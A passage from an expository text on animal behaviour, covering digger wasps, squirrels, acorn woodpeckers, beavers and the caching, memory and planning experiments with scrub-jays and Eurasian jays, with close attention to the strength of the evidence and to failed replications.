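Normally the wasp follows rules 1, 2 and 3, and the larva gets its food. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres while she is inside, she follows rule 4, then rules 1 and 2, and ends up back inside the burrow with the prey lying at the entrance. Nothing in the rules records that she has already been in, so she could repeat this for as long as the experimenter does. One extra piece of memory would break the loop. (Real wasps are more complicated, as described below.)

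Natural selection explains why the rules fit together so well. Wasps whose movements tended to leave food beside an egg had more surviving offspring, which inherited the tendency. A wasp can follow these rules without foreseeing a larva.

Unlearned behaviour can also correct errors as they occur. Beer (1964), in *Ethology*, describes an experiment on flies by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt. A fly turns with vertical stripes that move across its field of view. It does not make this turn when it moves past stationary stripes, although its eyes receive similar stimulation. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suspected that the fly's nervous system compares the stimulation it receives with what the fly's own movement should produce, and corrects only the difference. To test this, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and glued it in place, which swapped left and right for its eyes. Each correction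 now increased the error, and the fly spun in small circles until it was exhausted. If they were right, even a fly makes a sort of prediction, but only to control its own turning.

### The squirrel on a bare floor

The best-known fixed action pattern in a mammal is probably a squirrel's nut-burying, which it performs even on a bare floor. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963), in *Angeborenes und Erworbenes im Verhalten einiger Säuger* ("The innate and the acquired in the behaviour of some mammals"), discusses how to rear squirrels and several other mammals in isolation. As later writers usually tell it, he raised young squirrels alone, on liquid food, in cages with nothing to dig. When he finally gave them nuts, each squirrel ate some, then carried one to a corner, scratched at the hard floor, put the nut down, pushed it with its snout and made covering movements with its paws, although the nut remained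 in plain view.

If that account is accurate, squirrels need no practice or experience of winter to make the burying movements. The account is weaker evidence about what they want, because a squirrel that did want to hide a nut would also struggle on a bare floor, and scratching in a corner might be the best it could do. The evidence that they lack this goal would be stronger if they ignored loose soil nearby, or treated a nut in plain view as hidden and never tried to move it. The account also comes from retellings, which can leave out awkward details.

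The way squirrels learn to open hazelnuts gives a fuller picture of what they inherit. In *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen* ("On the development of the squirrel's nut-opening technique"), Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956) followed 21 European red squirrels. Beginners gnawed all over the shell until it gave way somewhere. One male opened his first nut at 60 days old. His 14th nut, at 76 days, still had many useless tooth marks, but by his 39th, at 94 days, he had mastered an efficient method. He gnawed a groove to the tip on one broad side and a matching groove on the other, then pried the shell in half with his lower teeth. Four squirrels that got no hazelnuts until adulthood began by gnawing holes, and took three or four weeks to learn to split the nuts.

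Twenty of the 21 squirrels ended up with this method. (The exception was a delicate female, who may not have been strong enough.) Eibl-Eibesfeldt concluded that the method comes largely from the structure of the nut, and that squirrels don't inherit the whole technique. Gnawing is easier along the fibres of the shell than across them, and a shallow groove along each broad side gives the teeth a good grip. In his view, squirrels inherit only three movements (turning the nut, gnawing it and levering with their teeth) and learn to combine them usefully through practice. They keep trying to lever even when they have gnawed the grooves in the wrong place and the shell can't split.

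Many kinds of objects can trigger this behavior. Young squirrels took an interest in any object up to the size of a walnut that they could pick up and turn in their paws, including wooden cubes and imitation nuts made of glass or cardboard. At first they also gnawed empty and wormy nuts, and only later learned to reject them, often by smell alone. But even experienced squirrels found glass nuts irresistible, and tame ones regularly stole Christmas tree ornaments and hid them. A glass ornament is inedible, but it apparently has enough of the features that make a squirrel store something.

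Critics of the early ethologists thought the word "innate" discouraged people from asking how a behaviour develops. Beer gives the example of chimpanzees, which at a certain age fear snakes even if they have never met one. Chimpanzees that have had no chance to learn to see don't show this fear, so it depends on experience, though not of snakes. Isolation experiments can miss such influences because they remove only the experiences that the experimenter has thought of. Lorenz (1965) describes a compromise popular among his colleagues, in which purely innate and purely learned behaviour are the ends of a continuum. Opening nuts fits somewhere in the middle, while burying them seems closer to the innate end.

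Wild squirrels don't bury every nut they find. Delgado and colleagues found that fox squirrels cached 99% of their hazelnuts in autumn but 76% in summer, and that in both seasons they ate more peanuts than they cached. Squirrels that flicked their heads while holding a nut cached it about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for those that didn't. The caching sequence may be fairly fixed once it starts, but whether it starts depends on the nut and the season. Delgado and Jacobs add that caching varies least in autumn, so someone who watched squirrels only then would probably overestimate how rigid their behavior is.

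### Storing more than an animal can use

Acorn woodpeckers usually wedge each acorn into its own hole. Over generations, they can drill thousands of small holes in one tree or a few neighbouring ones. The biologist Walter Koenig, who has studied them for decades, tells KQED's *You'd Never Guess What an Acorn Woodpecker Eats* that he knows of no other animal that stores acorns individually in trees. In December 2022, a pest controller named Nick Castro found a pile of acorns in the chimney of a California house. KUNR (2023) reports that they filled eight rubbish bags and weighed 700 pounds (about 320 kilograms). Castro estimated that the pile had been 20 to 25 feet high and that a pair of birds had spent at least two to three years on it. More birds may have been involved, since FOX Weather's *See the more than 700 pounds of acorns that Woodpeckers hoarded* describes several woodpeckers arriving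 during the work to make more holes. These are a contractor's figures, but the birds had clearly stored a great deal of food, most of it probably out of their reach.

Beer reports that ethologists came to think many behavior sequences end when the animal receives a particular pattern of stimulation. For a woodpecker, this might be the sight or feel of an acorn stuck firmly in its hole. An acorn that falls down inside a wall would not provide that stimulation, and the hole would still look empty. This is only a guess about the mechanism, but it would explain why woodpeckers following a rule that works well in trees could keep adding acorns until they filled a chimney.

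Hamsters and other rodents that keep one large store can also collect much more than they eat. But a store that looks excessive at the end of one winter may still have been the right size. Suppose a rodent needs 100 nuts in a mild winter, 200 in an average one and 400 in a harsh one, and that 60% of winters are mild, 30% average and 10% harsh. It then needs 160 nuts per winter on average. Suppose also that storing a nut does the rodent 1 unit of harm, while eating one that it needs in winter does it 30 units of good, because it may otherwise starve.

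| Nuts stored | Eaten on average | Left over on average | Average benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,900 |
| 160 | 124 | 36 | 3,560 |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 160 | 240 | 4,400 |
| 500 | 160 | 340 | 4,300 |

The best of these stores is 400 nuts, even though the animal leaves 300 of them uneaten in six winters out of ten. It should store another nut as long as the chance of needing it is greater than what the animal loses by storing it divided by what it gains from having it when needed, which here is 1 in 30. If thieves take half the nuts at random, the best store rises to about 800, because a nut that would be useful only in a harsh winter still has a 5% chance of being both needed and there.

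Instead of doing this calculation, a rodent could follow a rule such as "when full, store whatever nuts are around". This could come close to the best result because the supply of nuts runs out by itself. Squirrels seem to follow a similar rule, since they generally don't start storing food until they are full.

People often call this kind of storing "compulsive", which could mean that something has gone wrong in the animal or merely that it follows a rule without checking whether each act is useful. The chimney is good evidence that the woodpeckers follow such a rule, but poor evidence that something has gone wrong in them. Their behaviour evolved among trees, and a healthy bird following the rule could fill a chimney. To show a malfunction, researchers would need to find that some birds store very differently from others in the same conditions, or that their storing leaves them worse off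 on average in the places where woodpeckers normally live.

Storing acorns is different from hoarding disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose in people who have lasting difficulty parting with possessions, whatever their value, and whose lives suffer as a result. Castro joked that the bird was "a bit of a hoarder", but a full chimney doesn't show that a woodpecker is distressed or would have trouble giving up an acorn.

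### Beavers and the sound of running water

Lars Wilsson, a Swedish zoologist, reared young beavers apart from their parents. When he released them into running water, they built nearly perfect dams on their first attempt, according to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*. In still or very slow water, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing. But when Wilsson played the sound of running water, they built over the loudspeaker, even on dry concrete. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* adds that when he hid the speaker in a concrete wall, they piled mud and sticks against the wall.

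In the most informative test, Wilsson let water escape silently through a clear pipe, where the beavers could see it, and played the sound of escaping water from a speaker somewhere else. The beavers followed the sound and covered the speaker. In a stream, the noise of water usually comes from where it is escaping, so building towards the noise keeps the pond full.

This shows what the beavers responded to, but their goal is less clear. Mental Floss describes them as convinced that the speaker was the source of the leak. If so, they had a sensible goal and a false belief. Or they might simply have built wherever they heard water, with no idea of a leak. An experimenter could test this by letting a beaver discover that covering a speaker never changes the water level. A beaver that wanted to keep its pond full should eventually stop, while one that only responded to the sound should continue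 as long as it could hear it. It would also help to know whether any of Wilsson's beavers eventually plugged the pipe. Popular accounts of animal experiments tend to leave out this kind of detail, as one famous case shows.

### The wasp that repeats its inspection

In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge described a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. Dennett, who used the story repeatedly over three decades, asked whether people might also be sphexish in less obvious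 ways.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she always went down alone. But he also tested a colony in another district, where the wasps soon seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Later observers got mixed results too:

| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the prey was moved |
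|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She dragged it straight in after four to seven moves, on three separate days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

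Fabre's forty repeats don't show that the wasp would never have stopped. In Brockmann's study, 22 wasps either repeated the visit every time or broke the loop, and 12 of them repeated it every time. If all 22 had the same chance of breaking the loop on each trial, that chance would be about 4%, since 0.96^15 is close to 12/22. A wasp with this chance would repeat the visit forty times in a row about one time in five (0.96^40 ≈ 0.2). The assumption of equal chances is crude, and the differences between Fabre's colonies suggest that some wasps were much more persistent than others.

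The repeated visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. A wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn a new way to turn. Brockmann thought carefully repositioning the prey was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep, sandy slope lose her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. The seventh time, she dragged it above the entrance, held it back with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

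Wooldridge mentioned none of this, although his probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, included the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. Philosophers and computer scientists then repeated his version for decades. Keijzer suggests that it was useful both to people who wanted to contrast human and insect minds and to people who wanted to compare them. He also thinks it appeals to our automatic tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents.

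Neither side of the original dispute was neutral. Fabre opposed evolution and believed that God had given each species its behaviour. He treated the flexible colony as an exception without explaining why. The Peckhams were Darwinians who expected to find variation. Baerends and Teschner later found both rigidity and flexibility, though Baerends emphasised the rigidity and Teschner the flexibility.

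### What selection favours and what an animal wants

When people say that an animal's goal is to survive the winter, they may mean that selection favoured its behaviour because it helped animals survive winter, that its behaviour responds to signs of winter, or that the animal represents winter and wants to survive it. Each of these could be true without the others.

| Animal | Benefit that selection probably favoured | What the animal responds to | Evidence on what it represents |
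|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | Food when little is growing | Objects it can turn like a nut, adjusted for nut type and season | Unsettled by the burying movements |
| Acorn woodpecker | Food in winter | Probably acorns and suitable holes | Unsettled by the full chimney |
| Beaver | A pond that stays full | The sound of running water | Perhaps a leak, perhaps only a noisy place |
| Digger wasp | Well-fed larvae | Prey lying at the entrance | In one species, the state of several nests |

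Beer warns against assuming that responses share a single control mechanism just because selection favoured them for their joint result. Other researchers had treated several measures, such as how readily a bird leaves the nest when its partner arrives, as interchangeable signs of one "tendency" to incubate. In his own work on nesting gulls, Beer found that one measure could contradict the others. These responses all help to keep eggs warm, but they need not come from a single drive.

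Of these, the benefit that selection favoured is the easiest to mistake for something the animal wants, because we usually explain our own actions by their intended results. A squirrel that steals a glass ornament is failing if its goal is to have food in winter, but succeeding if its goal is to hide smooth, round things. We can't tell from the theft alone which description is better, or whether the squirrel has a goal at all. (What a trained AI agent pursues can likewise differ from what its training rewarded, as a later section describes.) Devaluation tests, like the one with rats and levers, give better evidence of what an animal wants.

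### How much one rigid act reveals

Baerends's wasps repeated their visits up to twenty times, but they could also remember what their nests needed. Each female looks after several nests at different stages and visits each one without prey before deciding how much to bring. When Baerends changed the number of caterpillars inside artificial plaster nests, the wasps adjusted their deliveries to the supplies and the growth of the larva. A single inspection affected what they did for the rest of the day and even the day after. Experiments that only moved their caterpillars around would not have revealed this memory.

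A rigid result is therefore fairly good evidence about the tested act, under the cue that triggered it. It is weaker evidence about the species, since Fabre's colonies differed and so did Brockmann's individuals, and very weak evidence about the animal's other abilities. People flinch when a ball hits a glass screen in front of their faces, even if they know the glass is there, but this doesn't mean they can't plan.

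Persistence can also be part of good problem-solving. The University of Exeter describes an experiment in which grey squirrels had to work out which levers to push or pull to make a hazelnut fall from a box. More persistent squirrels solved the problem more efficiently, while frequently switching tactics slowed squirrels down. An animal that gave up its usual method at the first failure would often abandon a method that was about to work.

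Inferring broad abilities from one flexible performance would be just as risky. Beer cites experiments in which ants and rats learned to run the same maze, though in quite different ways. The rats then did better on new mazes, while the ants, if anything, did worse.

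## What do food-storing animals know about their stores?

Squirrels need little practice to bury nuts, but burying a nut is only worthwhile if the squirrel can find it again weeks or months later. Biologists long assumed that grey squirrels could not remember where their nuts were and had to find them by smell. In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) tested this with captive squirrels. Each squirrel buried 10 hazelnuts alone in an outdoor arena and returned after 2, 4 or 12 days, when there were nuts at its own sites and at sites other squirrels had chosen. A squirrel relying on smell should have done equally well at both, but the squirrels dug up more nuts at their own sites. A squirrel that prefers a certain kind of digging spot could do this without remembering anything, though this explanation is less likely the closer together the two sets of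 sites are.

Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* mentions an experiment in which grey squirrels remembered up to 24 caches for up to two months. It also reports that laboratory-reared squirrels can use the relative positions of landmarks, such as bushes and trees, to find their way back.

### Sorting nuts by kind

Fox squirrels sometimes bury each kind of nut in its own area, but simpler rules could produce much the same pattern. Delgado and Jacobs designed their experiment partly to rule these out. They gave 45 wild squirrels 16 nuts each (four almonds, four hazelnuts, four pecans and four walnuts) and recorded the position of every cache by GPS. Depending on the session, they handed out the nuts in runs of one kind or in mixed order, and either at one place the squirrel had to return to or wherever it had just buried the last nut.

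Squirrels that returned to one place to get nuts stored the different kinds in largely separate areas, even when the nuts came in mixed order. When squirrels received mixed nuts as they moved from place to place, the storage areas for at least three kinds overlapped. The effect of the order in which squirrels received the nuts depended strongly on where they received them (r = 0.78 for the interaction).

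One simpler rule is to bury a few nuts in one area and then move on to another. The squirrels seem to have done this when they were given nuts as they moved around. But the rule can't explain how they sorted a mixed series, in which no two nuts in a row were the same kind. Another rule is to carry heavier nuts further, which would put pecans with walnuts and hazelnuts with almonds. When the nuts came in runs, the areas for pecans and walnuts overlapped by 52%, compared with 12% for hazelnuts and almonds, so the squirrels may sort partly by size. In mixed sessions, the overlaps were 23% for the larger pair and 21% for the smaller.

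Delgado and Jacobs suggest that sorting makes caches easier to remember, much as people remember a phone number better in groups of digits. Rats benefit from this kind of order. In a maze with twelve arms and three foods, they collected their favourite food in fewer visits when each food was always in the same arms. But Delgado and Jacobs did not measure whether squirrels found sorted nuts more easily.

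Squirrels also adjust their effort to the season and the nut. Delgado and colleagues tested 10 squirrels in summer and 13 different ones in autumn, so differences between individuals may account for some of the seasonal difference. A squirrel could make these adjustments by responding to the nut in its mouth and to how much food is around, without remembering its other caches or predicting winter.

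### What, where and when

Western scrub-jays, North American members of the crow family, store insects as well as nuts, so some of their food rots. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) tested whether the birds keep track of how long ago they hid each food. The jays were hand-raised, so the experimenters could control what the birds knew about rotting. One group learned that wax worms, which jays prefer to peanuts, were still good after 4 hours but had decayed after 124 hours. A second group always found fresh worms.

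Each bird then hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and worms in the other. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, the experimenters removed all the food before the tests, so the birds could not smell it or notice discoloured sand. After 4 hours, both groups searched mainly for worms. After 124 hours, the first group searched for peanuts and the second still searched for worms.

The jays hid the two foods in separate sessions 120 hours apart, so the first group could have simply searched the side they had used more recently. This would lead them to whichever food they had hidden last, worms or peanuts. *Time in mind* reports that follow-up work found evidence against explanations based on how familiar each side seemed.

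Another experiment avoided the problem by having the birds hide both foods on the same day. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes it as one of the most demanding memory tests with birds. On each of three days, jays hid peanuts in one half of a new tray and crickets in the other. On days 4 and 5 they got the first two trays back and found that crickets now went bad within three days, although in earlier experiments they had lasted that long. On day 6 they got the third tray back and searched less for crickets than for peanuts.

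The jays had hidden the crickets in the third tray before learning that they would spoil. To avoid these crickets, the jays had to combine an older memory of what was where with newer information about the food's value, as the rats did with the devalued lever. This result alone would also fit a new dislike of crickets in general, so it is better evidence for "what" and "where" than for "when". The evidence for "when" comes from birds whose preference changes with the delay. *Why might animals remember?* (2024) cites jays that learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, so they can't simply be following a rule that old food is bad.

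Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like". The jays' behaviour meets criteria for remembering a particular event, but it doesn't show whether they relive the event as a person might. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports an older, previously unpublished study that replicated the main findings and addressed some of the alternative explanations. This is encouraging, though a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence. Most of the work also took place in captivity, and *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how memory affects caching in wild animals.

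A simple mechanism can be enough for a memory like this. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) describes networks that learn by strengthening connections between units that are active together. In a simulation with about 20,000 caching events, three foods and 1,000 possible sites, these networks stored which food was at which site, and how long it had been there, well enough to guide the search.

### Storing food for a later need

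Jays use past experience to find their caches, and they might also take the future into account when deciding what to hide. Researchers have tested this using specific satiety, the temporary loss of appetite for a food an animal has just eaten plenty of. Jays that have eaten their fill of one food usually hide less of it too, so caching depends partly on what they want at the time. It is harder to tell whether they can store a food they don't want now because they will want it later.

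In a 2007 experiment, Sérgio Correia and colleagues let jays fill up on one food before hiding food, and then let some of them fill up on a different food before recovering their caches. These birds came to store more of the first food, which they didn't want when hiding it but would want at recovery. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The prospective cognition of food caching and recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, had already reported that jays hide less of a food if it is always rotten or stolen when they return. They argued that the delay between hiding and recovery was too long for ordinary reward and punishment to work, and inferred that jays are capable of a form of "mental time travel".

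*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler explanation called mnemonic association. When a jay finds a peanut it wants, it remembers having hidden it there, and this memory links the good result to the earlier action despite the delay. The next time, the jay hides more peanuts in that place. It has learned from the outcome, as the habit learner in the digging example did. This would explain Correia's result if the birds changed what they stored only after they had recovered caches at least once.

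Caroline Raby and colleagues published an experiment in 2007 that avoids this problem. On six consecutive days, jays spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, one that always had food at that time and one that never did. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both compartments for the first and only time. They put more in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store each food in the compartment that had lacked it. They had never recovered any caches in the experiment, so they could not have learned which caching choices were rewarded.

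A jay might do this without planning, simply because it tends to hide food in places where it hasn't found that food before. Amodio and colleagues call this compensatory caching. Spreading food out would make sense even for an animal that doesn't plan, because a thief that raids one place gets only part of the store. Wild American crows gathering walnuts, for example, never hid them near the trees and sometimes carried them up to two kilometres away.

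Brea and colleagues suggest an even simpler mechanism. In their model, while a bird is near a possible caching site and hungry for a particular food, its tendency to store that food there slowly grows. A jay that spends three hungry mornings in one compartment will then store more food there in the evening. Neither explanation requires the bird to expect another hungry morning.

### A test that separates planning from spreading food out

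Raby's jays would have made the same choice whether they were planning or compensating, since the compartment without breakfast in the past was also the one likely to lack it in the future. Amodio and colleagues separated the two possibilities by making the food come and go. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days and got food only on every other day. For birds that started with food, the schedule was as follows:

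| Compartment | What the bird found | What it should expect next | Who should store food there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Food on days 1 and 7, none on day 4 | None on day 10 | A planner |
| Second | Food on day 5, none on days 2 and 8 | Food on day 11 | A compensator |
| Third | Food on days 3 and 9, none on day 6 | None on day 12 | A planner that looks three days ahead |

On the ninth day, about three hours after the last visit, the jays could hide food in all three compartments. They followed neither pattern; a jay called Quito, for example, hid 9, 8 and 8 items. Amodio and colleagues compared several statistical models and gave a probability of 0.72 to the one in which the compartment made no difference, 0.16 to compensating and 0.002 to planning. An earlier version of the experiment with two foods also supported neither explanation.

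These results are evidence against a large effect of either kind in these birds, but only six jays completed each experiment, and each jay had only one test per experiment. In the earlier version, one jay hid nothing and another hid a single item. The task was also harder than Raby's, so a jay that can plan for breakfast might still fail it. The birds had to track two overlapping cycles from 15-minute visits, whereas Raby's jays spent two hours at a time in compartments that never changed.

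A separate attempt to reproduce the breakfast result with Canada jays also failed. Brea and colleagues think its sample of six birds may have been too small. Small samples are also a concern for many of the positive results, since a small study that happens to find a large effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. For now, the breakfast experiments suggest that scrub-jays might plan, but don't establish it.

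*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014) tested for another sign of foresight, whether jays consider how soon they will get their food back when they cache it, and found no evidence that they do. This is only weak evidence against planning, since a jay might expect to recover its food and not mind waiting.

### Moving food after another bird has watched

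Jays can remember where they saw another jay hide food and steal it later. Owners often respond by re-caching, which means digging the food up when they are alone and hiding it somewhere else. In experiments published in 2001, Nathan Emery and Clayton let scrub-jays hide worms in trays, either in private or in view of a jay in the next cage. Several hours later the birds got their trays back in private, and they re-cached a larger share of the worms they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. They also did this when they got a "watched" tray and a "private" tray back at the same time.

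Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton later found that jays re-cached more if the onlooker had been dominant than if it had been subordinate. The jays also seemed to move food mainly from the tray nearer the onlooker, but there were too few birds for a statistical test. One interpretation is that jays have some elements of a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing and wanting to others. A jay might re-cache because it understands that the onlooker saw where the food went and now knows where to find it.

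van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, reproduced these patterns with a simulated bird that has no idea what others see or know. It remembers where it has hidden food and searched, and recent or repeated events leave stronger memories. It doesn't remember whether another bird was present. The model works roughly like this:

1. Being watched is stressful, so each time the bird hides a worm, there is a 60% chance that it immediately digs it up and hides it elsewhere. The chance is 80% for a dominant onlooker and 40% for a subordinate one in the experiment that compares them.
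2. The bird still remembers hiding food at the sites it has just emptied.
3. Hours later, when it is alone, it searches the sites it remembers and finds many of them empty.
4. Failed searches are stressful too. If failures make up more than about 60% of its searches in a tray, with stronger memories counting for more, it re-caches any worm it finds there.

The simulated birds moved each worm 1.29 times on average while being watched, close to the 1.2 times observed in real jays. At that rate, a watched bird that hid ten worms would remember about 23 sites, up to 13 of them empty. A bird that hid ten worms in private would remember ten sites, all with worms in them. The watched bird therefore finds many more sites empty later, and re-caches more, without remembering that anyone was there.

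Explaining the results for the tray near the onlooker takes one extra assumption, that jays have learned to hide food far from others. The simulated birds put only about a quarter of their worms in the near tray. With fewer worms there, more of their searches failed, and they re-cached a larger share of what they found.

The model produces all these patterns from impressively few assumptions, although van der Vaart and colleagues tuned some of the numbers to match the real birds. They also acknowledge that other results need additional rules. For instance, scrub-jays seem to keep track of which onlooker saw which cache. The model could account for this if seeing the same onlooker again revived the bird's earlier stress. Only jays that have stolen food themselves appear to re-cache, perhaps because only they have learned that the experimenters move trays between cages.

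### Testing the stress explanation

If stress makes jays store more food, any cause of stress should do so, including the loss of their caches. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this prediction with eight jays. The birds hid an average of about 14 peanuts in one tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. The birds had also spent time with another tray when they had no food to hide. They later got one of these two trays back, along with a new tray and 40 peanuts.

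The jays stored about as many peanuts after the theft as when they got back the tray they had never filled (p = 0.73). They had apparently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray (p = 0.007). So losing food changed where the jays stored peanuts, but there was no sign that it made them store more.

In another experiment, the same jays hid peanut halves in a single tray, once while another jay watched and once in private. The experimenters had marked the halves to tell the two sets apart. When the birds were later alone, they retrieved a larger share of the halves they had hidden while watched (p = 0.031) and re-cached more of them (p = 0.010). These are one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The first p-value would be about 0.06 in a two-tailed test, so the retrieval result is suggestive but not strong. Still,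 stress from failed searches does not easily explain this selectivity, since the two sets were in the same tray and often near each other.

These results make the stress model much less plausible, but they don't refute all of it. Van der Vaart and colleagues made four predictions, and Thom and Clayton tested one. The most important of the others is that watched jays already move their food repeatedly while hiding it. Thom and Clayton counted how many items the birds hid in that session but not how often they moved each one, so they could not test this prediction.

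Even if the stress model is wrong, jays may not understand what an onlooker knows. A jay could follow the rule "move whatever I hid while another bird was there", perhaps after learning that such food tends to disappear. This rule requires quite a rich memory of who was present when the jay hid each item, but the jay doesn't need to think about what the other bird saw.

### Eurasian jays and onlookers

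Some of the most specific claims about what jays understand come from studies of Eurasian jays, and these claims have held up less well. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, gave the birds one tray behind a transparent barrier and another behind an opaque one. When another jay was present, the birds hid a larger share of their food in the tray it could not see. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, a 2017 study of Eurasian jays and scrub-jays, reported that the birds preferred to store food that an onlooker had just eaten plenty of and so was less likely to steal.

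Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) tested whether jays could combine information about what an onlooker can see and what it wants, in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*. If they could, a jay in the first experiment should have preferred the hidden tray most strongly when the onlooker still wanted the food. The median bird put 17% of its items there in that case, compared with 50% when the onlooker had already eaten its fill of that food. This difference was opposite to the prediction and not statistically significant.

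They then tried to reproduce the original effects separately. In a direct repeat of Legg and Clayton's experiment, the median share in the hidden tray was 50% with an onlooker and 44% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all five experiments, they found no significant effect of what the onlooker could see or wanted. In four of the seven comparisons with a clear prediction, the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

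The failed replications do not establish that Eurasian jays ignore what others see and want, although *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021) summarises the findings in roughly those terms. Most of the analyses included only seven birds, so they could have missed a modest effect. Many of the birds had also taken part in the original studies and were now about five years older, so they might have lost the motivation to protect their food. But the replications were done in the same laboratory with much the same equipment, so the original effects were probably smaller than they first appeared, if they existed at all.

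There is better evidence that Eurasian jays respond to whether another bird is present. *Caching at a distance* (2016) found that they preferred to store food further away when another jay was watching, but not in private. They had no such preference when eating powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they weren't just avoiding the other bird. A jay could behave this way by following a simple rule about distance.

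### Simulating 28 experiments

Each of these simpler explanations covers only a few results, so a critic could fairly complain that sceptics invent a new one whenever they need it. Brea and colleagues therefore built one general model and tested it on 28 published experiments with food-storing birds. Eleven mainly concerned memory, eleven planning and five satiety, and one was a control.

The simulated bird has three main parts. The first tracks its hunger for each food. The second stores what the bird has hidden, where, and how long ago. Connections that represent a new cache move from one layer of the network to the next over successive nights, so the layer that responds when the bird recovers the food indicates the cache's age. The third stores the bird's preference for hiding each food in each place, which changes with experience.

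An experiment by Selvino de Kort and colleagues illustrates the third part. Jays could hide worms in tray A but not in tray B, which was covered. For some birds, the experimenters moved the worms from A to B before the birds returned. After two rounds, these birds preferred to hide food in B when both trays were open, while birds whose worms had stayed in place still preferred A. In the simulation, the sight of tray A reactivates the memory of the worm. When the worm turns out to be missing, the preference for hiding worms in A weakens, without the bird having to imagine a future theft.

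Brea and colleagues compared this with a bird that plans. Before hiding food, it looks through its record of past events for a similar situation, replays what happened next and becomes less likely to use a place if the replay ends in failure. They also tested versions of the first bird with one or more parts disabled:

| Simulated bird | Results compared with the full model |
|---|---|
| Full model without planning | – |
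| Planner that replays past events | No better overall |
| Fixed caching preferences | Worse on the planning experiments |
| Also without cache memory | Worse on the memory experiments too |
| Also without hunger control | Worse on the satiety experiments too |

The full model reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests in only about half of the experiments when it simulated as many birds as the real experiments had used, and in 85–90% when it simulated ten times as many. So even if the model were right, many of the original experiments would often fail to replicate with the same number of birds. This is one reason not to treat a single failed replication as decisive.

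An important weakness of the model is that Brea and colleagues adjusted its settings separately for each experiment. When they used the same settings for all 28, it could not reproduce how much the results varied, perhaps because the season or other unrecorded conditions differed between experiments. They also compared it with only one planning model, and another might explain the results better. The comparison therefore shows that these results can be explained without planning, but it doesn't rule out that jays plan. Brea and colleagues have proposed an experiment that should distinguish their two models with a moderate number of birds.

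The findings differ in how much they require of the animal:

| Finding | Simplest explanation that currently fits |
|---|---|
| Squirrels find their own nuts | Memory for places |
| Squirrels sort nuts from one source | A link between each kind or size of nut and an area |
| Scrub-jays search for different foods after different delays | Memory of what is where and how old it is |
| Scrub-jays stop storing food that comes back rotten or stolen | Learning at recovery, with the help of cache memory |
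| Scrub-jays store food where they had no breakfast | A tendency to store where they have been hungry, or to spread food out |
| Scrub-jays move food they hid while watched | Probably a memory of whether another bird was present |
| Eurasian jays respond to what an onlooker sees or wants | No reliable effect to explain yet |

None of the results about what jays store requires them to predict the future. But when Brea's simulated bird decides where to search for food, it recalls what is in the tray and takes into account the food's age and its own current hunger for that food. The planner in the digging example did much the same with worms and nuts. Brea and colleagues call their model "model-free" because of how it learns where to store food, but its cache memory contains information that could be used to predict what searching each place would yield. By the definition used here, that memory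 is a small world model, though it covers only the bird's own stores.

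## Do animals that excel at one task excel at others?

Biologists have two hypotheses about whether animals that excel at one task excel at others. The first is that natural selection shapes separate abilities for separate needs. A jay that depends on stored food should then be good at remembering what it hid, where and how long ago, without being better at anything else. The second is that animals have a common ability that raises their performance on many tasks, so success at one should predict success at others. Both could be partly true, since a common ability could exist alongside some specialized ones.

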